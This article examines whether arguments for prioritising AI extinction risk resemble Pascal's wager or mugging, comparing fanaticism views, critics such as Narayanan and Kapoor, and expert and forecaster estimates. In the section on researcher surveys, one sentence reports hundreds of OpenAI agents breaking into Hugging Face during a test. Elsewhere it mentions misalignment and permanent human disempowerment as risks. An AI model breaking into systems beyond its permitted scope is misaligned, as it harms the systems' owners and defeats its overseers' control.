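# Anti-fanaticism arguments and the ranking of catastrophic AI risk

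## Expected value, Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

In decision theory, fanaticism is the view that a chance of a prize, however small the chance, is better than any given sure good if the prize is large enough. Anti-fanaticism is the view that some probabilities are so small that no prize or loss, however large, should outweigh a sure good. The dispute goes back to Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century argument for believing in God, and it now regularly comes up in debates about the risks of artificial intelligence.

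The fanaticism objection comes up in debates about AI risk because money and attention are limited. Some people would spend them first on AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster caused by AI, through misuse or loss of control. Others would start with systemic harms, the large, spread-out damage that ordinary AI use can do, such as inequality, concentrated power, surveillance and a degraded information environment. The case for putting catastrophe first depends heavily on how much is at stake. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that the risk is too speculative to come first. Other critics say that anyone who multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous loss is repeating Pascal's wager.

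### Ranking by expected value

They object to a standard calculation, in which an option's expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager*, a player pays one dollar to toss a fair coin, and collects three dollars on heads and nothing on tails. Overall she gains two dollars or loses one, so playing has an expected value of (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or half a dollar. Not playing has an expected value of zero, so she should play.

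Charities can be ranked the same way. Kosonen's *Expected Value Fanaticism* compares Charity A, which saves one person for certain, with Charity B, which has a 1% chance of saving 1,000 people. Charity B will probably save nobody, but it ranks above A because its expected value is 10 lives. The ranking stays the same if the probability falls and the number of lives rises in proportion. Kosonen's Charity Z has a 10⁻²⁶ probability of saving 10²⁷ lives, which is also 10 lives in expectation. It therefore ranks above A too, even though a donor who chooses it lets one person die and will almost certainly save nobody.

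Philosophers who prioritize extinction risk do this calculation with very large populations. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions today. Their main estimate of the expected number of future beings is 10²⁴, and they also consider more cautious estimates of 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The smallest assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species. Even with that estimate, they calculate that cutting near-term extinction risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a million lives.

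They concede that there is no hard quantitative evidence for AI. Their guess, which they regard as highly conservative, is that the chance of an AI catastrophe over the coming century is at least 0.1%, and that a well-targeted billion dollars would avert at least 1% of that risk. The billion dollars would then reduce the probability of catastrophe by at least 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000. On these figures, every $100 of it does as much good as saving 100 lives if the future holds 10¹⁴ people, and a trillion lives if it holds 10²⁴. The same $100 spent on malaria bednets saves about 0.025 lives.

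### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

Pascal argued that believing in God is the best bet, without trying to prove that God exists. The best-known version of his argument fits in a small table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for any finite values.

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

Let p be the probability that God exists. Wagering for God has an expected value of ∞ × p + f₁ × (1 − p), which is infinite for any p above zero, while wagering against God has a finite expected value. Wagering for God therefore has the higher expected value whether p is one in two or one in a trillion.

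Critics have attacked nearly every part of this argument. A strict atheist can set the probability that God exists at zero, and some philosophers doubt that an infinite reward makes sense at all. The best-known objection is that there are many possible gods, including ones who punish Pascal's sort of believer. If a god who admits only atheists to heaven is also possible, then belief and disbelief both offer a chance of infinite reward, and expected value no longer favours either. These last two objections depend on the reward being infinite. The argument for working on extinction risk doesn't need an infinite reward, and neither does the thought experiment that modern critics usually have in mind.

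In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows denote repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion, and 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion 3s. The number in the threat is vastly larger still, but takes only six symbols to write.

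The threat's brevity causes trouble because Solomonoff induction, a common way to make Occam's razor precise, assigns a hypothesis a probability that halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that describes it. The mugger can make his threat astronomically worse by adding a few symbols, which lowers its probability by only a modest factor. Yudkowsky was worried about an AI that calculated this way, since tiny differences in the probability of absurd stories would then decide everything it did. He did not think anyone should pay, and would sooner doubt his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, but he admitted that he had no satisfactory solution.

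*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retells the story as a dialogue in which the mugger has forgotten his gun. He offers instead to come back tomorrow with many times the contents of Pascal's wallet. Pascal thinks there may be one chance in 1,000 that he would keep such a promise, so the mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times the contents. Pascal sensibly replies that the bigger the promise, the less he believes it. The mugger then claims to have magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The 10 livres in his wallet are worth one happy day of life to him, so at those odds a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would be a fair deal. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion, which makes the expected gain 100 happy days, minus the one Pascal gives up. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics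 and hands over the wallet.

When Pascal begins to wonder whether he is confused about infinities, the mugger assures him that his own powers are "strictly finite". This rules out the easy objection, available against infinite rewards, that all infinities are the same size and cancel out. Finite stakes cancel only if they balance exactly. If paying is even slightly more likely to save lives than to end them, that small difference in probability is multiplied by the enormous number of lives at stake.

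Pascal's weakest move is probably agreeing to name one probability that covers every possible promise. He could have kept to his first answer and lowered his credence as the offers rose, but it would have to fall at least as fast as the promises grow. Yudkowsky's point that very large numbers can have short descriptions is a reason to doubt that any ordinary standard of simplicity would make it fall that fast. The remaining options are to pay the mugger, to cap how much value counts, or to give very small probabilities less weight than expected value gives them, as discounting rules do.

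Bostrom's mugger is easy to dismiss because he claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who claims no magical powers. He wants a pint in a pub, and he relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic credences, however minute, about how everyday actions might affect it. This brings the mugging much closer to the arguments people actually make about extinction.

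### Fanaticism, anti-fanaticism and the view between them

Anyone who pays in all such cases, provided the offer is large enough, is a fanatic in the technical sense. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) gives the standard definition of fanaticism, and *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) defines its opposite. Slightly simplified, the definitions are as follows.

- Fanaticism: for every finite value v and every probability ε above zero, there is a finite value V such that a probability ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.
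- Anti-fanaticism: there is at least one sure good and one probability above zero such that the sure good is better than any prize whatever at that probability or a lower one.

Fanaticism and anti-fanaticism both have a counterpart for losses, which matters most for extinction. A fanatic about losses will accept a guaranteed bad outcome to avoid a minuscule risk of another outcome, if that other outcome is terrible enough. An anti-fanatic will at least sometimes run the risk, no matter how terrible the possible outcome.

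Fanaticism follows from expected value if value has no upper limit, but it has few defenders. Wilkinson, one of them, shows how counterintuitive it can be with a case he calls Dyson's Wager. A donor can give $2,000 to a bednet charity, which would certainly prevent one death, or to speculative research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that might in the far future sustain infinitely many blissful lives. Even if the donation has only a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of making the difference, the research has the higher expected value. Wilkinson grants that this conflicts with his own intuition, and he stresses that a large enough finite number of lives gives the same result. Tarsney has a starker case, a choice between a hundred good years for certain and a one-in-10¹⁰⁰ chance of an even better life, with instant death otherwise. He thinks most of us would take the hundred years,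 however good the better life was.

Wilkinson thinks such reactions should not count for very much, because people generally handle small probabilities badly. He cites evidence that jurors convict as readily when a fingerprint match has a one-in-100 chance of being false as when the chance is one in a million, and that many people rate an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than a riskless one. This weakens the intuition but doesn't show that it is wrong, since someone can misjudge the gap between 1% and 0.0001% and still be right to refuse odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰.

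A better reason to take fanaticism seriously is that it is easy to reach by small steps. In a case Kosonen describes, the devil visits someone with one year left to live and offers ten happy years with probability 0.999, and immediate death otherwise. That looks like a good trade. He then offers a hundred years with probability 0.999², and keeps offering ten times as much life for a 0.1% cut in its probability. After some 50,000 trades, the chance of surviving is below one in 10²¹. Anyone who wants to stop before then has to accept one of two uncomfortable claims, either that at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny drop in probability, or that a series of improvements can leave you worse off.

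Tarsney points out that someone can reject both fanaticism and anti-fanaticism, which he treats as claims about what rationality requires. They can hold that rationality permits either preference between a sure good and a long shot, or that it permits having no settled preference. Tarsney calls this middle ground permissivism and recommends a version of it to people who find fanaticism repugnant. In the AI debate, an argument against fanaticism therefore does not by itself show that a long shot at preventing extinction should rank below a sure benefit. It may show only that nobody is obliged to rank the long shot first.

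### A two-option example

The rest of this discussion uses an invented example in which a government has 1 billion dollars to spend on one of two programmes. Option S is certain to prevent systemic harm equal to 10,000 lives. Option C lowers the probability of human extinction from a baseline of 1%, the chance if the government does nothing, to 0.999%. This reduction of 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000, is the size that Greaves and MacAskill estimated for the same sum. The discussion also uses a figure of 10¹⁶ future lives, a round number between their two cautious figures.

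| | Counting 8 billion present people | Counting 10¹⁶ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| Option S | 10,000 lives | 10,000 lives |
| Option C | 8 × 10⁹ × 10⁻⁵ = 80,000 lives | 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁵ = 10¹¹ lives |

C's expected value is eight times S's if only people alive today count, and ten million times S's if future people count too. The table slightly overstates C's advantage because it counts only the harm S directly prevents, and a more equal society or a healthier democracy might well have long-run benefits.

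The smaller lead is also fragile, because whether extinction comes first on present lives alone depends on contestable cost figures. Counting only present people, C costs $12,500 per life. Greaves and MacAskill put bednets at around $4,000 per life and assume that the price holds at scale, so a billion dollars of bednets would save 250,000 people, more than either option. *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, contains a similar calculation for biological risks. It starts from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 3% risk this century and assumes that $250 billion would remove one hundredth of that risk. This comes to $104,167 per present life, though the post treats the figure as conservative and settles on $1,000 as an optimistic guess. Including 10¹⁶ future lives puts extinction far ahead, and this is where readers start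 to see a resemblance to Pascal's mugging.

However, a Pascal's mugging requires a very small probability as well as enormous stakes. An Effective Altruism Forum entry, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, warns that people sometimes use the term for any case with enormous stakes. Bostrom's Pascal gave the mugger one chance in 10 quadrillion. Option C changes the probability by 100 billion times that much, and its baseline probability is larger still. But these figures are invented, so they leave open whether real estimates of AI catastrophe lie in the range where fanaticism is a worry, and whether S would rank above C if someone did discount small probabilities.

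## Four objections that share the name "Pascal's wager"

Critics who compare AI risk to Pascal's wager may be making any of at least four objections. They may think that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, that the stated loss is so large that any probability of it would justify action, that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability, or that no single actor can change the probability by more than a tiny amount. A reply to one of these objections often doesn't address the others. Some critics would change their minds if they came to believe that the chance of catastrophe was 10%, but others would not. Telling a critic that many experts say 10% doesn't help if the critic thinks the experts are guessing.

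The quickest way to find out which objection a critic is making is to ask what would make them drop it.

| Objection | Question for the critic | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny probability | Would you drop the objection if you thought the chance was 10%? | Evidence that the chance is not tiny |
| Inflated stakes | Would you drop it if the argument counted only people alive today? | An argument that works without astronomical numbers |
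| Ungrounded number | Would an estimate of 80% bother you just as much if nobody could explain it? | A method behind the estimate, or a policy that does not depend on one |
| Tiny difference | Would you accept the argument for a whole government but not for one donor? | Evidence that the action changes the probability enough to matter |

A critic can answer yes to more than one of these questions.

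### Tiny probabilities

The tiny-probability objection is sometimes plainly right. In 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler sued CERN, the European physics laboratory, fearing that its particle collider might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. As Leben recalls in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), most physicists dismissed this as extremely unlikely, though none of them declared it impossible. They disagreed with Rössler about the probability, and would presumably have left the machine off if they had put it at 10%.

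The writer Cory Doctorow comes close to saying the same about AI in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), a post on his blog Pluralistic. He had shared a stage in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the deep learning methods behind today's AI, who insisted that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing horrible things made it irresponsible not to take precautions. This sounded to Doctorow like Pascal's wager. He does not believe that AI is intelligent or that current statistical techniques will lead to intelligence, and he calls worrying about superhuman AI a distraction at best. He never gives a probability, so it is unclear whether he thinks the chance is one in a thousand, one in a trillion or zero.

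Doctorow's own objection to the wager is that nobody would know when they had lost it. By his count, the world has already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build superhuman AI, and if the next few trillion also fail, believers can always ask for more. This is a fair objection for investors to consider, but that money went into building AI, and Bengio was arguing for precautions against it. Fire insurance can be worth buying even if there is never a fire. Doctorow's objection also applies to precautions, though less strongly, since a decade without a catastrophe would not prove that the danger was never there.

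He would put present harms first. He fears limited liability companies, which he regards as runaway artificial life forms that have already captured legislatures and courts. He proposes to Bengio that the two camps first build the open, auditable public technology they both want, as a defence against corporations. If the "evil god" is still a threat after that, he will help fight it.

The usual reply to the tiny-probability objection is that people who work on AI risk do not think the probability is tiny. Ozy Brennan makes this reply in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, on the blog Thing of Things. Brennan asked people in AI safety how likely they thought human extinction was within the next decade, and they gave figures like 10%, 20% or 50%, and occasionally 99%. People reason about 10% chances all the time, and Brennan points out that 1% is ordinary too, since roughly 1% of Americans are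 in prison or jail at any given moment. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The philosopher Huw Price made the same reply earlier, starting from a rule of safety engineering. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023), which grew out of a preprint with Matthew Connolly, holds that the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. As a very crude guide, Price suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. By that standard, a 1% chance of human extinction is 100,000 times too high. Price accepts that his rule is open to Pascal's mugging, since anyone could use it to forbid almost anything by claiming a big enough disaster. He says that in practice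 people will have to rely on the expertise of whoever is raising the alarm. But he thinks the objection is irrelevant to AI, where "claimed probabilities of disaster are very far from tiny".

The word "claimed" matters because Brennan and Price are both describing what worried people believe. Brennan notes that people who conclude that extinction is imminent tend to take jobs trying to prevent it, so a survey of AI safety workers will produce high estimates. Brennan reluctantly gives a figure of about 1%. Forecasters outside the field go lower still, with a median of 0.38% by 2100 among the trained forecasters in one 2022 tournament. All of these figures are far higher than the one chance in 10 quadrillion that Bostrom's Pascal gave his mugger. The reply therefore succeeds against a critic who assumes that the argument for AI risk work starts from a minuscule probability. It doesn't show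 that 10% is correct, and Doctorow can still say that Hinton is wrong.

### Inflated stakes

Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* is a better target for a critic of inflated stakes. Bostrom starts with a fairly modest estimate that Earth has room for about 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each, if it stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. Cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would then be worth 10⁸ lives. He then considers a future in which humanity spreads through space and runs minds on computers, and estimates that it would contain at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length.

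To be cautious, he gives this estimate only a 1% chance of being correct, and he asks what it would be worth to reduce existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point. That reduction is 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻², or 10⁻²⁰. The expected value is then

10⁵² lives × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives.

Bostrom states the result as a hundred billion times the value of a billion human lives, or 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰, which is 10 billion times larger. The error understates his case and doesn't change his conclusion, which illustrates what critics dislike about the method. If an error that large leaves the advice unchanged, the probabilities do little to constrain it. The reduction in risk he considers is also 10,000 times smaller than the probability that his fictional Pascal assigned to the mugger's promise.

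Counting only people alive today shows how this calculation differs from others that resemble it. A reduction of 10⁻²⁰ applied to 8 billion people saves less than a billionth of a life, so Bostrom's argument depends entirely on the future population. A 1% chance that everyone alive dies amounts to 80 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates fall in between. If only present lives count, their billion dollars would do a great deal of good, but less than the same money spent on bednets. Their case for putting the prevention of extinction ahead of all other uses of money therefore depends on future people, though the case for spending substantial sums on it may not.

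Leben goes further than Bostrom by treating the loss as infinite. He holds that a plausible chance of infinite loss outweighs any finite benefit, and that the destruction of humanity by AI is plausible and perhaps infinitely bad. Together these views imply that nobody should build advanced AI. His plausibility threshold lets him dismiss Rössler's black hole while still counting AI as a risk, but above that threshold a 1% chance and a 90% chance carry the same weight.

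Leben also finds it plausible that humanity could die out because it failed to build AI and could not survive some other threat without it. Both choices then carry an infinite expected loss. He concludes that the infinities cancel and that humanity should build AI for its ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease.

Leben's last step needs a tie-breaking rule that he doesn't supply. An infinite loss plus an end to poverty is still an infinite loss, so expected value alone ranks the two choices equally. The cancellation also disappears once the stakes are finite. If building AI carried a 5% risk of extinction and not building it carried a 1% risk, the four-point difference would matter enormously. Anyone who works with finite numbers of lives therefore has to estimate and compare both probabilities, a step that people can skip in the infinite version.

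Many defenders of AI risk work agree with the critics about arguments of this kind. Brennan calls it silly to argue that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of influencing septillions of beings must be the most important thing to work on. People reason badly about such small probabilities, and countless other absurd possibilities would have to count as well. One of Brennan's examples is that human extinction might be good because it would let blissful, virtuous crabs evolve. Brennan also cites the optimizer's curse, the tendency for the option that looks best to be overestimated. The more speculative the estimate, the larger the overestimate is likely to be.

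Yudkowsky rejects tiny-probability arguments about existential risk altogether. He thinks the flaw in Pascal's wager is the low probability, not the high stakes. He regrets inventing the phrase "Pascal's mugging", since people now use it for any high-stakes proposal, whatever its chance of success. He thinks that if one project has only a tiny chance of affecting the fate of the world, some other project should have a larger chance of an equally huge effect, and people should work on that one. This argument depends on a better project existing, so it doesn't work for someone who thinks every available way of preventing catastrophe is nearly hopeless.

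### What Narayanan and Kapoor object to

Narayanan and Kapoor object both to inflated stakes and to ungrounded numbers. In July 2024 they published *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. In a section headed "Beware Pascal's wager", they argue that the trouble comes when people put such estimates into an expected-value calculation.

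Their first complaint is about the stakes. They write that some people give extinction an unfathomably large negative value because it would prevent all the lives, physical or simulated, that might otherwise follow. On that view existential risk should always be everyone's top priority, which reminds them of Pascal. They are glad that policymakers give little attention to decision methods that involve infinities, but they think the idea strongly influences the AI safety community and explains some people's conviction that AI should come first.

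That fairly describes where Bostrom's arithmetic leads, although his numbers are finite. Not all the absurd results of multiplying by infinity carry over to huge finite numbers, and a critic of Bostrom has to explain why those numbers should not count in full.

Their second complaint does not depend on future people. They say that even a catastrophe short of extinction would put billions of lives at risk. At a 1% chance, they argue, the expected harm is so high that governments would have to raise spending on the problem by orders of magnitude and consider draconian measures such as stopping AI development. Earlier in the essay they write that an estimate of 10% over a few decades would "obviously be high enough" to make the issue a top priority for society.

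Narayanan and Kapoor therefore agree with Brennan and Price that 10% and even 1% are large probabilities. But they deny that anybody has good grounds for either number, because no past event is similar enough to AI extinction to provide a frequency, and no reliable theory predicts it. They open with the example of a forecast that gives an 80% chance of aliens landing within ten years. Nobody would act on that forecast without asking for evidence, even though 80% is far larger than the tiny probabilities in Pascalian arguments. They suspect that published estimates are too high, and think even the trained forecasters may be overestimating wildly, but say there is no way to know.

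Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat probabilities below a few percent as negligible either. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%, they said her figure was about a thousand times too high for that label. That puts their limit for optimism at around 0.015%.

They accept what would follow if a 10% estimate were credible, so quoting one does not answer them. An answer would have to explain where the number came from or propose measures that would be worth taking without it. They favour measures that would help on balance even if the risk were negligible. They are much more hostile to restrictions on AI development, partly because they think a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

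Brennan and Price put the burden of proof on sceptics instead. Brennan thinks that not knowing whether a technology will kill everyone is itself a reason for heavy regulation, and compares those who want certainty first with the companies that used scientific doubt to delay action on climate change and the ozone layer. Price argues that wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk is so much worse than wrongly worrying about it that sceptics need the stronger case. No new probability estimate would settle this disagreement, because it is about what a government may do while the estimates remain poor.

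### A tiny difference

The comparison to Pascal's wager may best fit an objection that can be made even if the probability of catastrophe is high. In a comment on Brennan's post, a reader who works in AI safety wrote that even if existential risk is not vanishingly small, the amount by which a typical person can influence it is. This objection concerns how much a person can change the probability, while Brennan's figures of 10% and 1% are baseline probabilities.

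In the invented example from earlier, Option C lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 from a baseline of 1%. If 10,000 people carried out the programme and shared the credit equally, each would account for a reduction of one in a billion. Someone deciding whether to become the ten-thousandth staff member could call that a Pascalian bet while agreeing that the government should fund the programme. Yudkowsky replies that any large effort that either succeeds or fails will change the probability of success only slightly per dollar, and that an argument becomes Pascalian only when the whole route to a good outcome has a tiny chance of working. This seems to describe accurately how people usually talk about wagers, but an individual donor still has to decide whether a one-in-a-billion reduction is worth funding.

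A higher baseline probability of catastrophe does not necessarily mean that work to prevent it makes a larger difference. Someone who thinks catastrophe is 99% likely and almost impossible to prevent may have less reason to work on it than someone who thinks it is 5% likely and fairly easy to avert.

### The claim that systemic harms matter more

Narayanan and Kapoor address the ranking directly in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They see AI as a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, that people can and should keep under control, and they expect its effects to spread over decades. The systemic harms the essay lists include inequality, concentrated power, surveillance, entrenched discrimination, mass job losses in particular occupations and democratic backsliding.

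"If AI is normal technology", they write, these harms become far more important than the catastrophic ones. They argue this because the harms come from people and organizations using AI to pursue their own interests, which amplifies society's existing instabilities. They point to the Industrial Revolution, which brought rapid urbanization, harsh working conditions and inequality. They consider such harms extremely serious but do not expect them to be existential.

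They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, by far the most speculative risk they discuss. By speculative they mean that the risk's true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Being speculative in this sense is no reason to ignore a risk. Astronomers responded to YR4 by measuring it more carefully, which resolved the question.

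The ranking depends on the "if", and the essay leaves open how likely that condition is to hold. Narayanan and Kapoor say that they cannot be certain of their predictions, are describing what they see as the median outcome, and have not tried to quantify probabilities. We can infer little about unlikely disasters from a median outcome, and the argument for working on extinction rests mostly on such disasters. In September 2025 they added, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. In that case, their ranking might reverse.

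Suppose a government is 90% confident that AI is normal technology and assumes that there is no extinction risk if it is. Option C then helps only in the remaining 10% of cases. If it still cuts the risk by one in 100,000 in those cases, it saves 8,000 present lives in expectation, slightly fewer than the 10,000 that Option S saves for certain. If 10¹⁶ future lives are also counted, C saves a million times as many lives in expectation as S. For someone who reasons by expected value, Narayanan and Kapoor's conditional claim can therefore change the result of a close comparison on present lives, but it makes almost no difference once future lives are counted.

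In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor avoid this result by rejecting cost-benefit analysis based on probabilities of AI risk. They repeat that infinities lead such analysis to absurd conclusions, and add that nobody can reliably estimate the policies' effects either, since a restriction meant to prevent catastrophe might make one more likely. They prefer policies that remain useful, or at least harmless, if the main assumptions behind them prove false.

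Kapoor and Narayanan have not withdrawn any of this. *At a glance*, the newsletter's index page, still listed the 2024 essay as foundational in September 2026. But their arguments have changed. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which they published in the newsletter in May 2026, gives no probability of catastrophe and does not mention Pascal. They accept that AI poses risks of misuse and that precaution is sometimes warranted, but they want a stronger justification for restrictions that come before any clear evidence of harm, that burden companies not directly responsible for it, or that bypass normal democratic procedures.

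They also argue that restrictions would achieve little, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones, so limiting access gains a few months at most. They would rather spend on resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, through measures such as better screening of synthetic biology orders and stronger cyber defences for hospitals and power grids. This argument is closer to the tiny-difference objection than to anything in their 2024 essay, except that they apply it to a whole class of government policy. Someone who put the baseline probability of catastrophe at 10% could accept this objection and still spend heavily on resilience.

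## Estimates of AI catastrophe compared with proposed thresholds

Several mathematicians and philosophers have proposed a probability below which a risk should be ignored, so comparing numbers can settle part of the tiny-probability objection. Every median estimate of AI catastrophe from the main surveys and tournaments is above every proposed threshold. The lowest median, the 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 that trained forecasters gave in 2022, is 38 times the highest threshold, the one in 10,000 that the French naturalist Buffon proposed in 1777. Some people put the risk at effectively zero, which might be below a threshold, but they rarely give a number.

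### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in late 2022. Over several months, AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events such as elections and wars, estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers paid them for persuading others.

Participants in the forecasting tournament estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the median AI expert said 3%, with a quarter of the experts at 0.25% or less and a quarter at 12% or more. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Three quarters of the superforecasters said 1% or less, and the lowest quarter gave answers so small that they look like zero on the tournament's graph.

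The arguments changed few minds. A follow-up study found that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI. The gap between superforecasters and experts is large, but it matters little for the tiny-probability objection, since a critic who puts the probability at one in a trillion disagrees with the median superforecaster almost as much as with the median expert.

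The tournament is now four years old, and the participants made their estimates before most people had used a chatbot. Their question also left out disasters that kill billions but leave survivors, and futures in which people survive but permanently lose control to AI. Estimates of AI catastrophe in this broader sense should be higher.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The research project AI Impacts, which has surveyed authors at leading AI conferences and journals since 2016, surveyed 2,778 of them in 2023. It asked some for the probability that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high figures.

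That question has no deadline and counts disempowerment as well as extinction, so we should expect higher answers than in the tournament even from the same people. AI Impacts also asked about extreme outcomes in several other ways. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording, thought there was at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

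AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median estimate of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment was now 10% and the mean 18%, according to SMARTmania's Czech news article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. About a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in the survey, and 1,489 researchers answered this question. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* gives quartiles of 1%, 10% and 25% for a December 2024 survey, presumably the same one.

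The median doubled in about a year, but this is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it looks. Different people answered each time, and people who are unsure tend to pick round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. The answers are also old. The researchers gave them a year and a half before July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during a test.

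### Newer panels and individual estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a standing panel that forecasts AI progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company heads' predictions of imminent superintelligence. Even so, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. These forecasts are about the pace of progress rather than the probability of catastrophe, so they can't be compared directly with a threshold.

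Superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of the risk of extinction from AI dates from 2022, when they were much less worried than experts. They might have been less worried because they expected slower progress, but by spring 2026 they expected faster progress than experts on at least one measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when each group expected an AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. Superforecasters may no longer say 0.38%, though faster progress need not mean a higher chance of extinction.

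The Institute also asked its 2026 panel directly about catastrophe, defined as AI causing the deaths of at least 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article treats these surveys as the best available attempt to answer whether AI will kill everyone. It concludes that nobody knows, that AI probably won't, and that the odds are still worryingly high.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a larger expert study, used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. It was a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. In late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. They thought that if the world carried on as usual, 18 of the 24 each had more than a 10% chance of leading to a catastrophic outcome by 2030. The researchers' examples of a catastrophic outcome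 were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A million people are one in 8,000 of those alive today, and a severe cyberattack could cost $100 billion without killing anyone, so these percentages are not estimates of the probability of extinction.

The Delphi study is still useful for comparing catastrophic risks with systemic harms. With practical safeguards in place, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralization of power. If 10% is far too high to dismiss as Pascalian, that applies to both sides' main concerns.

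The highest estimates come from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports Irving's and Williams's figures and notes that Irving gave no time limit in the interview it cites. Hinton called a 10% chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" and added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

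These estimates can't be taken as typical. Irving is one of 12 current and former employees of AI companies whose interviews the non-profit Palisade Research has published. SMARTmania reports that Palisade found them through its own contacts and acknowledges that people with something to say were more likely to agree and that safety staff are over-represented. Self-selection can have a very large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event on AI risk where the audience answered a version of AI Impacts' 2023 question before the talks began. The median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the researchers' median.

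*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to AI Impacts' question. The models' median estimate was 10%, the same as the human researchers gave in 2024. This agreement is weak support at best for the human estimate, since language models learn from text that discusses the question and quotes the earlier surveys.

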